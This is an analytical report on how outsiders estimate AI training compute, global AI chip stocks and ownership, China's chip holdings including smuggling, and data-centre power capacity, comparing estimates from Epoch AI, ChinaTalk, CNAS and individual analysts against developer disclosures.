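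Nesov had earlier guessed that Anthropic initially trained the Opus 4.x models with about 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic. If those models are among the "most", as Nesov thinks likely for versions 4.5 to 4.8, the guess was too high by a factor of at least 3. Nesov published revised assumptions within hours of the news. In the table below, the token counts and totals follow from Nesov's other inputs and the counting formula.

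| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Hardware | About 50,000 H100s | About 25,000 H100s |
| Utilization when serving users | 60–70% | About 40% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.0 × 10^26 | 0.7 × 10^26 |

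Nesov had worked out the model's size from its price. Subtracting a plausible profit margin from Anthropic's known price per token gives the cost of serving that token. This cost depends on how many parameters each token passes through and how fully the chips are used. Chip utilization can differ a lot between serving users and training. If serving utilization is lower than Nesov assumed, each token costs more to serve, so a smaller model can explain the same price. A model half the size Nesov first estimated would need a serving utilization of about 30%. Nesov settled on 40%, with a model about a third smaller, and let the other assumptions account for the rest.

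One of those was the number of training tokens per parameter. Developers can spend a fixed amount of compute on a larger model with less data or a smaller one with more, and researchers estimate which mix gives the best result. For a model that activates an eighth of its parameters at a time, Nesov had used 120 tokens per active parameter and now uses 60, which halves the compute. Shrinking the model from 650 to 450 billion parameters cuts compute by another factor of 2.1, because at a fixed ratio a smaller model also trains on fewer tokens. Together, the two changes lower the estimate by a factor of 4.2.

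The number format doesn't affect that calculation, but it does affect an estimate based on the hardware. Nesov had assumed 8-bit training because Nvidia designed its Rubin chips to favour it. They run 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, whereas older chips run only twice as fast. Switching H100s from 8-bit to 16-bit halves the number of operations they perform in a given time, and using half as many chips halves it again. At 40% training utilization, both the old and the new version of the run would last just under three months. Overestimating the model's size and its training data therefore gives the same fourfold error as overestimating the number of chips and their speed.

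The revised figures are consistent with Anthropic's statement, but so are many others. For example, keeping 120 tokens per parameter and halving the model size originally assumed gives 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is also under the ceiling. The ceiling therefore shows that at least one of the original assumptions was wrong, but not which one. If the true figure is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, Nesov's new estimate is still nearly four times too high.

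Nesov has also lowered a forecast for Anthropic's next large model from 6 × 10^27 operations in 8-bit to about 1.5 × 10^27 in 16-bit. Rubin chips are about four times faster in 8-bit than in 16-bit, so the change of format may account for nearly all of this fourfold cut. Anthropic has postponed the model's initial training to January 2027.

### Guessing from chips and power

Estimates for Mythos are even less certain. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *My picture of the present in AI*, suggested about 10 trillion parameters in total, with perhaps 800 billion active, based on the memory of the Google chips that Anthropic would probably use to run the model. Another commenter asked why about one in eight parameters should be active, as in GPT-4, when the open-weight model Kimi K2 has about one in 30.

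The number of active parameters could determine whether Mythos is above or below 10^26 FLOP. At Nesov's revised ratio of 60 tokens per active parameter, a model with 800 billion active parameters would take 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP. If only one in 30 of the 10 trillion parameters were active, it would take 4 × 10^25. The real gap is probably smaller, since models with a lower active share tend to get more tokens per active parameter. In the latest comment, Nesov assumes 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5, which Anthropic's statement neither confirms nor contradicts.

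Some outsiders start from the power available to a developer. According to a comment under *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027*, Anthropic would have a gigawatt of Google's chips by late 2026, and a model with about 3 trillion active parameters might make the best use of training at that scale. Training it on 60 tokens per parameter would take about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The comment concerns what such a system could do by early 2027, so the December statement doesn't refute it, but the statement does show how far actual runs can fall below capacity. A gigawatt supports roughly 780,000 H100s, which would complete 10^26 FLOP in less than four days at 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic.

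According to 机器之心, Anthropic also uses its chips to serve customers, run experiments and generate training data, and Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. An outsider who assumes that all of a developer's chips are used for one training run will therefore overestimate the size of that run, even with an exact count of the chips.

### The correction to Claude 3.7 Sonnet

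Anthropic had already corrected an overestimate in early 2025. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, had placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a new generation of models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. On 2 March, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) posted Mollick's correction. Anthropic had told Mollick that the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

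The cost is more informative than the ceiling. Suppose the cost was $30 million and an H100 cost $2 an hour. That would buy 15 million hours, which at 40% utilization gives 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic or 4.3 × 10^25 in 8-bit. Reaching 10^26 FLOP at the same hourly price would cost about $140 million in 16-bit or $70 million in 8-bit. Only the 8-bit figure is even loosely compatible with "a few tens of millions".

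Mollick's figure of 10^26 can serve as a test here. Measured against Epoch AI's range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26, it was somewhere between about right and nine times too high, and Anthropic's own remark rules out that it was about right. Epoch AI's range can't itself serve as a test, because its analysts derived it from Anthropic's comments about cost.

Kaplan's chart of the loss data published in December 2026 shows the same loss, 0.279, for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic may therefore have built all three on one pretrained model and improved the later versions through further training. If so, 3.7 Sonnet should have taken slightly more compute than the 2.7 × 10^25 that Epoch AI's August 2026 table gives for 3.5 Sonnet. That would fit a cost of about $30 million, and Mollick's figure would be three or four times too high.

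### Models with published inputs

Some developers publish enough detail for anyone to check the total training compute. Meta's paper on Llama 3 reports 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The counting formula gives the same total. DeepSeek's technical report on DeepSeek-V3 lists 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The formula then gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches the figure in Epoch AI's database.

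DeepSeek also reported that training V3 took 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. The company trained the model largely in 8-bit. An outsider who knew the chip-hours and the format, and assumed 40% utilization, would have estimated 8 × 10^24 FLOP, 2.4 times too much. The chips achieved about 16% of their 8-bit peak, or 33% of their 16-bit peak, so an estimator who wrongly assumed 16-bit training would have come much closer. Nesov's earlier estimate for Opus also assumed 8-bit training. V3 shows that this assumption, even when correct, can inflate an estimate if the utilization isn't lowered to match.

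There is no comparable check for xAI's Grok 4 or OpenAI's GPT-5, and Epoch AI still labels both estimates Speculative.

The next table lists the cases where an outside estimate can be compared with information from the developer. The benchmark-based estimates come from Epoch AI's 2025 test of that method, not from published guesses.

| Model | Outside estimate (FLOP) | Basis of estimate | Based on developer's information (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ disclosed |
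|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | At least 10^26 | Mollick's grouping of models, February 2025 | 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 | 1 to 9, or more |
| Claude Opus 4.x | 3 × 10^26 | Nesov, from prices and hardware, before December 2026 | Under 10^26, if among the "most" | Over 3 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 4.6 × 10^24 | Benchmark scores | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3, middle size | 2.0 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores, without the Llama 3 family | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.2 |
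| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.5 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.9 |
| Llama 2-70B | 7.7 × 10^23 | Reported chip-hours | 8.4 × 10^23 | 0.9 |

### What Epoch AI has revised

Epoch AI's August table had no figures for 2026 Claude models, so the December statement couldn't show it to be wrong about them. The estimates that turned out too high came from individuals who guessed at values that Epoch AI, the main tracker, had left blank.

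Epoch AI's changelog for its model data records no change in response to the disclosure. The last entry dates from July 2025, when Epoch AI extended its documentation from notable models to every model it records. All three entries concern definitions, documentation and layout, and none lists a changed compute figure. The changelog for its chip data, by contrast, recorded the cut to its estimate for Amazon. Users have to compare saved copies of the model data to see how a model's figure has changed.

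Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4.5 rose nearly sixfold between its mid-2025 list and its August 2026 table, and no other figure changed much. The later table omits Claude Opus 4. The 2025 figure for that model was half of Nesov's guess for the Opus 4 series and about twice the total implied by Nesov's revision.

OpenAI's loss data offer some support for the increase in GPT-4.5's compute figure. 机器之心 gives GPT-4.5's pretraining loss as 0.876, clearly better than the 0.904 of GPT-4o and the 0.902 of o3, a later reasoning model. A much larger pretraining run would lower the loss, though better data could too. On Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores, however, GPT-4.5 scores 137 and o3 scores 149. GPT-4.5 seems to have used an unusually large amount of compute but achieved only moderately high scores, so an estimate based on scores was far too low.

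### Do the errors lean one way?

McCandlish's claim that people overestimate compute was about Anthropic's models, and it is consistent with Anthropic's two corrections, both of which were to figures that were too high. Outsiders also overestimate because they assume that a developer uses most of its chips for one run, trains in the fastest number format at normal utilization, and has methods no better than those behind earlier models. Kaplan attributes the low totals to rapid progress in methods, which makes estimates based on older models too high.

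For the industry as a whole, the errors look more like random scatter than a consistent bias. The largest revision in Epoch AI's data was upwards. The three benchmark estimates in the table were all too high, but they were among the method's conspicuous errors, not a random sample of the test results. Benchmark estimates are too high for efficient developers such as DeepSeek and too low for a model like GPT-4.5.

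Voluntary disclosures are a poor sample for judging whether outside estimates are biased. Suppose outsiders estimate the compute of 100 models, and 50 estimates are too high and 50 too low. If developers correct five of the high estimates and none of the low ones, every correction the public sees will be downwards, even though the estimates have no overall bias. Developers plausibly behave somewhat like this, because a low total makes a company look efficient and may place its model below a legal threshold, while a company that used more compute than people think has less reason to say so.

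Kaplan also had an argument to support, since the essay argues that the compute of a single run is a poor guide to a model's abilities. But self-interest doesn't fully explain the disclosure, because Anthropic had been asking legislators since June 2026 to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, which would bring more models under the rules.

An upper limit, such as Anthropic's "under 10^26", can only show that an estimate is too high. It would rule out an estimate of 3 × 10^26, but if an outsider had guessed 10^25 for a model that took 9 × 10^25, the statement would have appeared to confirm the guess, despite a ninefold error.

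The set of models that outsiders use for comparison is also incomplete. Epoch AI notes that models trained with less compute are less likely to be publicly documented or to meet its criteria for notability. If the missing models include efficient ones that score well, a curve fitted to the documented models will overestimate the compute used to reach a given benchmark score, even if every developer in the database reported its compute accurately.

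There is a case for lowering estimates for Claude models that start from prices or chips, perhaps by the factor of 3 or 4 by which Nesov's guess was too high. On this evidence, it would be a mistake to apply the same discount to models from OpenAI, Google or xAI. An estimate for GPT-4.5 that was probably already six times too low would have become about 20 times too low.

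## Estimating how many AI chips exist and who has them

AI developers can keep their computing secret, but listed chip companies have to publish accounts, so estimates of the world's stock of AI chips start from those accounts. For Nvidia, whose chips provide over 60% of the total, Epoch AI splits the company's reported quarterly revenue between chip models, divides each part by an estimated price and converts the resulting number of chips into H100-equivalents.

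### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI estimates in its January 2026 table that Nvidia sold about $23.3 billion worth of B300s, its newest chip at the time, in the third quarter of 2025. At $43,000 each, that is 541,000 chips. A B300's rated 8-bit speed is 2.53 times that of an H100, so these chips count as 1.37 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.16 to 1.61 million.

Revenue is the most certain part of the estimate. Nvidia reports its "compute" income separately from networking equipment, and software and cloud services made up only about $2 billion of roughly $100 billion in 2024. The split between chip models is less certain, though Nvidia gives a fair amount of detail when it presents its results. Price is the least certain, because it varies between customers and because Nvidia sells some chips on their own and others inside complete servers. Epoch AI uses a range of $22,000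 to $30,000 for the H100 and H200 in 2025. At those prices, $10 billion of revenue would mean between 333,000 and 455,000 chips.

Outside estimates of Nvidia's chip shipments can be checked against figures that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave in late 2025. Huang said that by October the company had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell-generation chips (mainly the B200 and B300), excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. In H100-equivalents, the model's total is 10.7 million, about 7% below the 11.6 million implied by Huang's figures.

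The agreement on Hopper chips is less impressive than it looks. In January 2026, Epoch AI fixed a bug that had made its code use higher prices than intended. The intended prices gave more H100s and H200s than Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and the total hardly changed. Huang's figure therefore helped to set the estimate that it now seems to confirm. The 15% shortfall for Blackwell is a better guide to the model's accuracy. (Huang's slide actually showed 6 million Blackwell "GPUs", counting the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately. Anyone who missed the small print would have doubled the number.)

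Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its total, but this makes little difference because sales have grown so fast. The chips listed for 2022 and 2023 in the January table add up to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, so even if owners had scrapped all of them, a total of 20 million would fall by only 8%.

### Google's and Amazon's own chips

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and doesn't say how many it has. But it buys them through Broadcom, a chip company that turns Google's designs into finished products and arranges their manufacture. Broadcom reported about $20 billion of AI chip revenue for 2025 and indicated that custom chips made up about 65% of it, or $13 billion. Most of that came from Google, whose spending Epoch AI estimates at around $12 billion.

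Epoch AI estimates the price of a TPU by adding Broadcom's profit to the cost of making the chip (silicon, memory, packaging and assembly). If a chip costs $5,000 to make and Broadcom keeps 60% of the selling price, Google pays $5,000 ÷ 0.4 = $12,500. Epoch AI's central estimate for the TPUv7 is $12,000. One semiconductor research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same money.

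The mix of TPU models matters even more than the price. If Google spent the whole $12 billion on the older v5e at $2,700 each, it would get 4.4 million chips, equivalent to 0.9 million H100s. The same money would buy only 2.9 million of the newer v6e at $4,100 each, but they would be equivalent to 2.7 million H100s. In January 2026, after advice from experts, Epoch AI assumed that Google had switched to newer models faster than it had previously assumed. Its estimate of Google's computing capacity rose by 36%, while its estimates of the number of chips and their cost rose by only 5% and 3%.

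Amazon's suppliers reveal less, so Epoch AI had to base its Trainium2 estimate on data-centre sizes. It later cut that estimate from 2.5 million chips to Amazon's own figure of 1.4 million. The bank Morgan Stanley had come closer in February 2025 by using supply-chain information to forecast that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, would make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. This fits Amazon's total once the chips from 2024 are added. Epoch AI's error of 1.1 million chips was large for Amazon but was only about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, under 4% of the world total.

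| Designer | Epoch AI's starting point | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Reported quarterly revenue | Average price |
| Google | Broadcom's AI revenue | Mix of TPU models |
| AMD | Data-centre revenue that also includes ordinary processors | AI chips' share of it (25–40% in one quarter of 2025) |
| Amazon | One disclosure of Trainium2 numbers | Older and newer chips, with little evidence on either |
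| Huawei | Analysts' chip counts | The counts themselves |
| Cambricon (China) | Units sold, from the annual report | Speed of the chip |

### How large the total is and how fast it grows

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the chips sold by the end of 2025 at around 20 million H100-equivalents, but gave no interval. Nvidia's chips account for about 13 million, which, judging by the B300 figure, could be off by up to 18% either way. Google's TPUs account for 3.1 to 4.5 million, and the remaining 3 million or so could be wrong by a factor of 1.5. If those errors are independent, a rough interval for the total is 17 to 23 million. Chips from designers that Epoch AI leaves out, such as Intel and Microsoft, would probably add less than 10%.

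The difference between the number of chips sold and the number running is larger than that error. Buyers need time to install chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two.

In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power of newly sold chips had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The AI Index's growth rate, 3.3-fold a year, matches an earlier Epoch AI figure. Epoch AI calculated both rates from quarterly sales, although it presents the higher one as growth in total available capacity. The rates differ because the higher one goes back to 2022 and so includes the rush for chips that followed the release of ChatGPT. In the January table, quarterly sales rise nearly sixfold in a year, from 91,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2022 to 534,000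 at the end of 2023. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, they rise 2.9-fold.

When sales growth slows, the stock of AI chips can grow faster than sales, but only for a while. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, from about 7 million to 20 million, so buyers added some 13 million. If additions now grow 2.5-fold a year, the stock will grow 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027. A planner who assumes 3.3-fold annual growth today will overestimate the growth of both sales and the stock. Growth may also be slowing further, although Epoch AI can't yet tell whether this is a lasting slowdown or a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

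### Counting clusters one by one

The alternative is to look for the chips where they are installed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used public data from 2019 to 2025 to list more than 500 AI supercomputers. A list like this can show where chips are, who runs them and whether they are switched on, which can't be worked out from a chip maker's revenue. In November 2026, for example, Epoch AI's *AI chips* listed an estimate of nearly 80,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis.

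But Epoch AI's cluster database omits most clusters. Epoch estimates that it covers 10 to 20% of the world's total performance, according to a news brief by Tech Jack Solutions. The two methods are easy to confuse, and the brief's headline does so by applying the 10 to 20% to the 3.3-fold growth rate. That rate comes from the sales data, which probably cover more than 90% of the world's AI computing.

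Low coverage makes the cluster database a poor basis for comparing countries. Operators in some countries publish much more than those in others, so coverage probably varies a lot between countries. Suppose the database covered 20% of American capacity but only 10% of Chinese capacity. If the United States actually had seven times as much capacity as China, the database would show 14 times as much.

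### Which companies have the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It assigns chips to owners using sellers' disclosures, press reports and, according to its *FAQ*, the public part of analysts' research. Assigning chips can introduce errors even when the sales figures are right. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%.

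Estimates of what AI developers use are more tentative. Epoch AI published its first set in May 2026 and a fuller one in September. The figures below are for the end of 2025 and come from the September set, except for xAI's, which is from May.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own disclosure of power capacity |
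| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A leaked OpenAI memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | None given | Two known sites in Memphis |

The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from the company's disclosed power capacity and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million, only 6% below the power-based estimate.

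The evidence on Anthropic's computing capacity conflicts. OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's. If Anthropic's chips were in proportion to its bill, it would have about 0.73 million H100-equivalents, below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. The mismatch may arise because Anthropic paid less for each unit of computing, or added most of its capacity late in the year. OpenAI also had an interest in how its rival looked to investors, though it isn't obvious whether that would raise or lower its figure for Anthropic.

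To estimate DeepMind's computing power, Epoch AI starts with Google's 5 million H100-equivalents, assumes 69% were running, and assigns 46% of those to DeepMind. Google has said about half of its AI computing serves its cloud business, but the division within each half is largely guesswork. DeepMind's share could be between a third and two-thirds.

Together, the five developers had about 6.2 million H100-equivalents, or 39% of the 16 million that may have been running. If only 12 million were running, the estimates for Google and Meta would also fall, but the five developers' combined share would still rise to close to half.

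### How much China has

Epoch AI uses customs records and domestic production to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Other estimates of China's share range more widely, mainly because they count different things.

The narrowest count of China's AI chips covers legal imports and Chinese-made chips. A press report quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* puts Epoch AI's figure for these at 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 6% of the 20 million sold worldwide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which first presented estimates of this kind, left out smuggled chips. Epoch AI added them on 30 April 2026. Its median estimate for smuggling is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which raises China's total to 1.82 million, or 9%. Someone comparing an early copy of the data with a later one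 could mistake this change of definition for a 57% increase in China's chips.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by an analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, also counts chips abroad that Chinese companies rent over the internet.

| Source of computing | ChinaTalk's median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
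| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's total is 1.82 million, the same as Epoch AI's. The match is partly coincidence, because ChinaTalk counts fewer smuggled chips and more Chinese ones than Epoch AI. It also partly reflects shared data, because ChinaTalk takes its numbers for Nvidia's legal sales and Huawei's chips from Epoch AI. A colleague at ChinaTalk separately estimated how much computing Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk is confident in its total only to within a factor of ten.

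A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP/s is 10^15 operations a second). That equals 1.6 million H100s if the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, and 0.8 million if it is for 8-bit.

The choice of unit affects estimates of China's total as much as smuggling does. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, has a lot of fast memory but low arithmetic speed, so 1.5 million of them count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at running trained models. Counting each H20 as one H100 for that purpose would add nearly 1.3 million H100-equivalents to China's total.

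### Smuggled chips

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. The sellers' claims about their stock implied around 100,000 H100s. Combining this with press reports, CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% interval from roughly 20,000 to 800,000.

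ChinaTalk reached its total of 452,000 H100-equivalents by adding an estimate for 2025 to the 140,000 earlier chips. It counted all the earlier chips as H100s, although CNAS had assumed that about a third were the much slower A100. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because of a single court case, in which prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

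Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the smuggling of AI chips to China from both ends of the trade. On the export side, Epoch collected indictments and press investigations covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly 90% of these come from two cases, Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, and courts haven't yet tested most of the allegations. Epoch then had to guess what share of smuggling comes to light, and its median was 25%, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 80% came to light, the total would be about 350,000, while if 10% did, it would be 2.8 million. After allowing for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, Epoch's median estimate was 530,000.

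On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the volume each one handles, much as CNAS had done, and got 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's, but the number of chips is only 23% higher. The rest of the gap comes from Epoch AI's assumption that a larger share of the chips were powerful Blackwells.

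Trade statistics offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the value per chip in the Supermicro case. This discrepancy makes large-scale smuggling more believable, but it covers only one route and may include chips from the known cases.

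### What the figures do to an export decision

In late 2025, Nvidia received permission to sell the H200 to China. Suppose officials were considering a licence for 500,000 H200s, each counted as one H100-equivalent, and wanted to know how much the sale would add to China's existing AI computing power.

| Estimate of China's computing | H100-equivalents | Increase from 500,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|
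| Epoch AI, without smuggled chips | 1.16 million | 43% |
| Epoch AI, with low smuggling estimate | 1.45 million | 34% |
| Epoch AI, with median smuggling estimate | 1.82 million | 27% |
| Epoch AI, with high smuggling estimate | 2.76 million | 18% |
| ChinaTalk, including rented chips | 2.8 million | 18% |
| ChinaTalk, top of its interval | 4.8 million | 10% |

An opponent of the sale could cite the top row and a supporter the bottom row, and both would be using published figures. The high smuggling estimate makes the sale look small, but it also implies that smugglers supplied 58% of the computing inside China, compared with 20% under the low estimate. A share as high as 58% is a reason to spend more on enforcement, so the high estimate helps the supporter less than it seems to.

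American rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips in other countries' data centres, so refusing the licence would not affect that computing. If ChinaTalk's median estimate of rented computing is right, a rule on cloud customers would affect more computing than stopping all smuggling would have, but this is the estimate ChinaTalk trusts least.

Some policy questions don't depend on national totals. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, calculates that the H200's processing performance is almost ten times the export-control threshold, which anyone can check against the chip's specifications. The licensing policy also requires evidence that sales to China won't reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes how to test this by converting chip numbers into the memory, packaging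 and silicon wafers needed to make them. For that test, officials need estimates of global production, which are much more reliable than any estimate of how many chips China has.

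## Measuring data-centre capacity

AI chips need buildings with enough power and cooling, so another way to estimate AI capacity is to measure data centres. These are hard to hide, but estimates of a single site's capacity can differ depending on whether an analyst counts what its owners have announced, what they are building or what is running.

### One campus, several sizes

Stargate is a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank to build AI data centres. At its first campus, in Abilene, Texas, the infrastructure company Crusoe has put up eight buildings. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. The table gives the campus's size in late April 2026, based on Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) and the more detailed *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

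| Stage | Abilene, late April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Announced | 2.1 GW, until OpenAI dropped a planned expansion |
| Contracted for OpenAI, and finished or under construction | 1.2 GW (eight buildings) |
| In the air permit application that Epoch AI cites | About 0.3 GW (two buildings) |
| Energized (connected to a working power supply) | A 200 MW substation and an on-site gas plant, with a 1 GW substation nearly ready |
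| Complete from the outside | About 0.6 GW (four buildings) |
| In use | About 0.3 GW (two buildings) |

The expansion OpenAI dropped is easy to count twice, because Microsoft has since partnered with Crusoe for an adjacent 900 MW site, which is about the capacity OpenAI gave up. A list that kept OpenAI's earlier 2.1 GW and added Microsoft's 0.9 GW would show 3 GW, but the two companies now plan 2.1 GW in total.

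Apart from the substations, these figures are total facility power. Each building has about 147 MW in total, of which 103 MW is for its computers (the IT load), so the finished Abilene campus is 1.2 GW by total power or 824 MW by IT load. Companies choose which figure to report. Vantage, the developer of another Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, gives its size as 1.4 GW of IT load. Epoch AI converts that to about 2 GW in total, because the climate is hot and the site's closed-loop cooling uses more electricity. Comparing Vantage's 1.4 GW with Abilene's 1.2 GW would make Shackelford look 17% larger, but it is about 70% larger when both sites are measured the same way.

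### From 1,000 MW to running chips

A company might announce a 1,000 MW campus, meaning total power once every building is finished. Epoch AI assumes a power usage effectiveness (PUE, the ratio of a facility's total power to the power its computing equipment uses) of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else. It also assumes that storage and other equipment outside the AI servers adds 14% to the servers' power.

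The last input is the power each chip needs, including its share of the server. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* cites a SpaceX investor filing, according to which the first 110,000 Nvidia chips at the company's Memphis site use about 210 megawatts, or 1.91 kilowatts each. Suppose also that half the campus's buildings are finished and 80% of their space is occupied.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
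| Announced power | – | 1,000 MW |
| Power for all computers | ÷ 1.4 | 714 MW |
| Power for AI servers | ÷ 1.14 | 627 MW |
| Chips at full build-out | ÷ 1.91 kW | 328,000 |
| Chips that fit in the finished buildings | × 0.5 | 164,000 |
| Chips installed | × 0.8 | 131,000 |

If the company had meant 1,000 MW of IT load, the full campus would hold 459,000 chips instead of 328,000. That ambiguity matters less than the state of construction, which reduces the chip count here by 60%. The occupied part has a capacity of 400 MW and would draw 240 to 320 MW on average, at the usual 60 to 80% of capacity. A grid operator who had planned for the announced 1,000 MW would have reserved three or four times that average.

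The same overheads explain the multiplier of about 2.5 in Stanford HAI's world total. Epoch AI's factors give a multiplier of 2.1 at hyperscalers and 2.4 elsewhere for Nvidia's recent GB200 servers. H100 servers use more power relative to their chips, so their multipliers are higher, at 2.5 and 2.9. Multiplying Stanford HAI's 11.8 GW of chips by 2.1 to 2.9 gives 25 to 34 GW, so the choice of multiplier alone could move the world total by about a sixth in either direction.

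### Counting fans from above

Epoch AI's analysts recognise AI data centres in satellite images by their outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and nearby substation. Cooling is the best visible guide to size, because the electricity that computers use turns into heat. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI worked out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, its floor area and the number and width of its fans. Then:

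IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead is there because the cooling also removes heat from lights and power supplies.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model estimated their cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. That is within 1% of the 211.7 MW obtained by applying standard conversions to the water flow listed in a permit, 144,480 gallons a minute. But Epoch AI knows the cooling capacity of only two sites. At others, it has compared the model's estimates with less direct evidence, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips, and the estimates were 77% to 118% of those values. It had tuned the model on the same data, so errors at new sites are probably larger.

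Epoch AI estimates that, overall, its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. With the 90% intervals used for most of its chip and model data, the factor would be about 1.5. The ranking of the largest sites is therefore uncertain. In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site first. Epoch AI has since ranked Colossus 2 first, at 1,246 MW to New Carlisle's 1,037 MW, but the two figures differ by a factor of only 1.2.

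Misidentifying cooling equipment can make a capacity estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI's cooling-tower formula gave 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size. The site's fans turned out to belong to air-cooled condensers, which need a different formula.

Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious outdoor cooling, so the method of estimating capacity from cooling equipment doesn't work on them. For New Carlisle, Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* instead uses a rule of thumb that a building starts operating about five months after its roof is complete. Early results fitted Amazon's own account. In October 2025, the head of its cloud business said about 500,000 chips were running there, which was consistent with the seven buildings Epoch AI had counted. But the site's latest estimated increase, from 910 to 1,037 MW in October 2026, is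 based on an assumed roof date, the five-month rule and four extra months for unfinished equipment.

Outsiders can check Epoch AI's arithmetic more easily than its interpretation of the images. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse them.

### Permits, utilities and company statements

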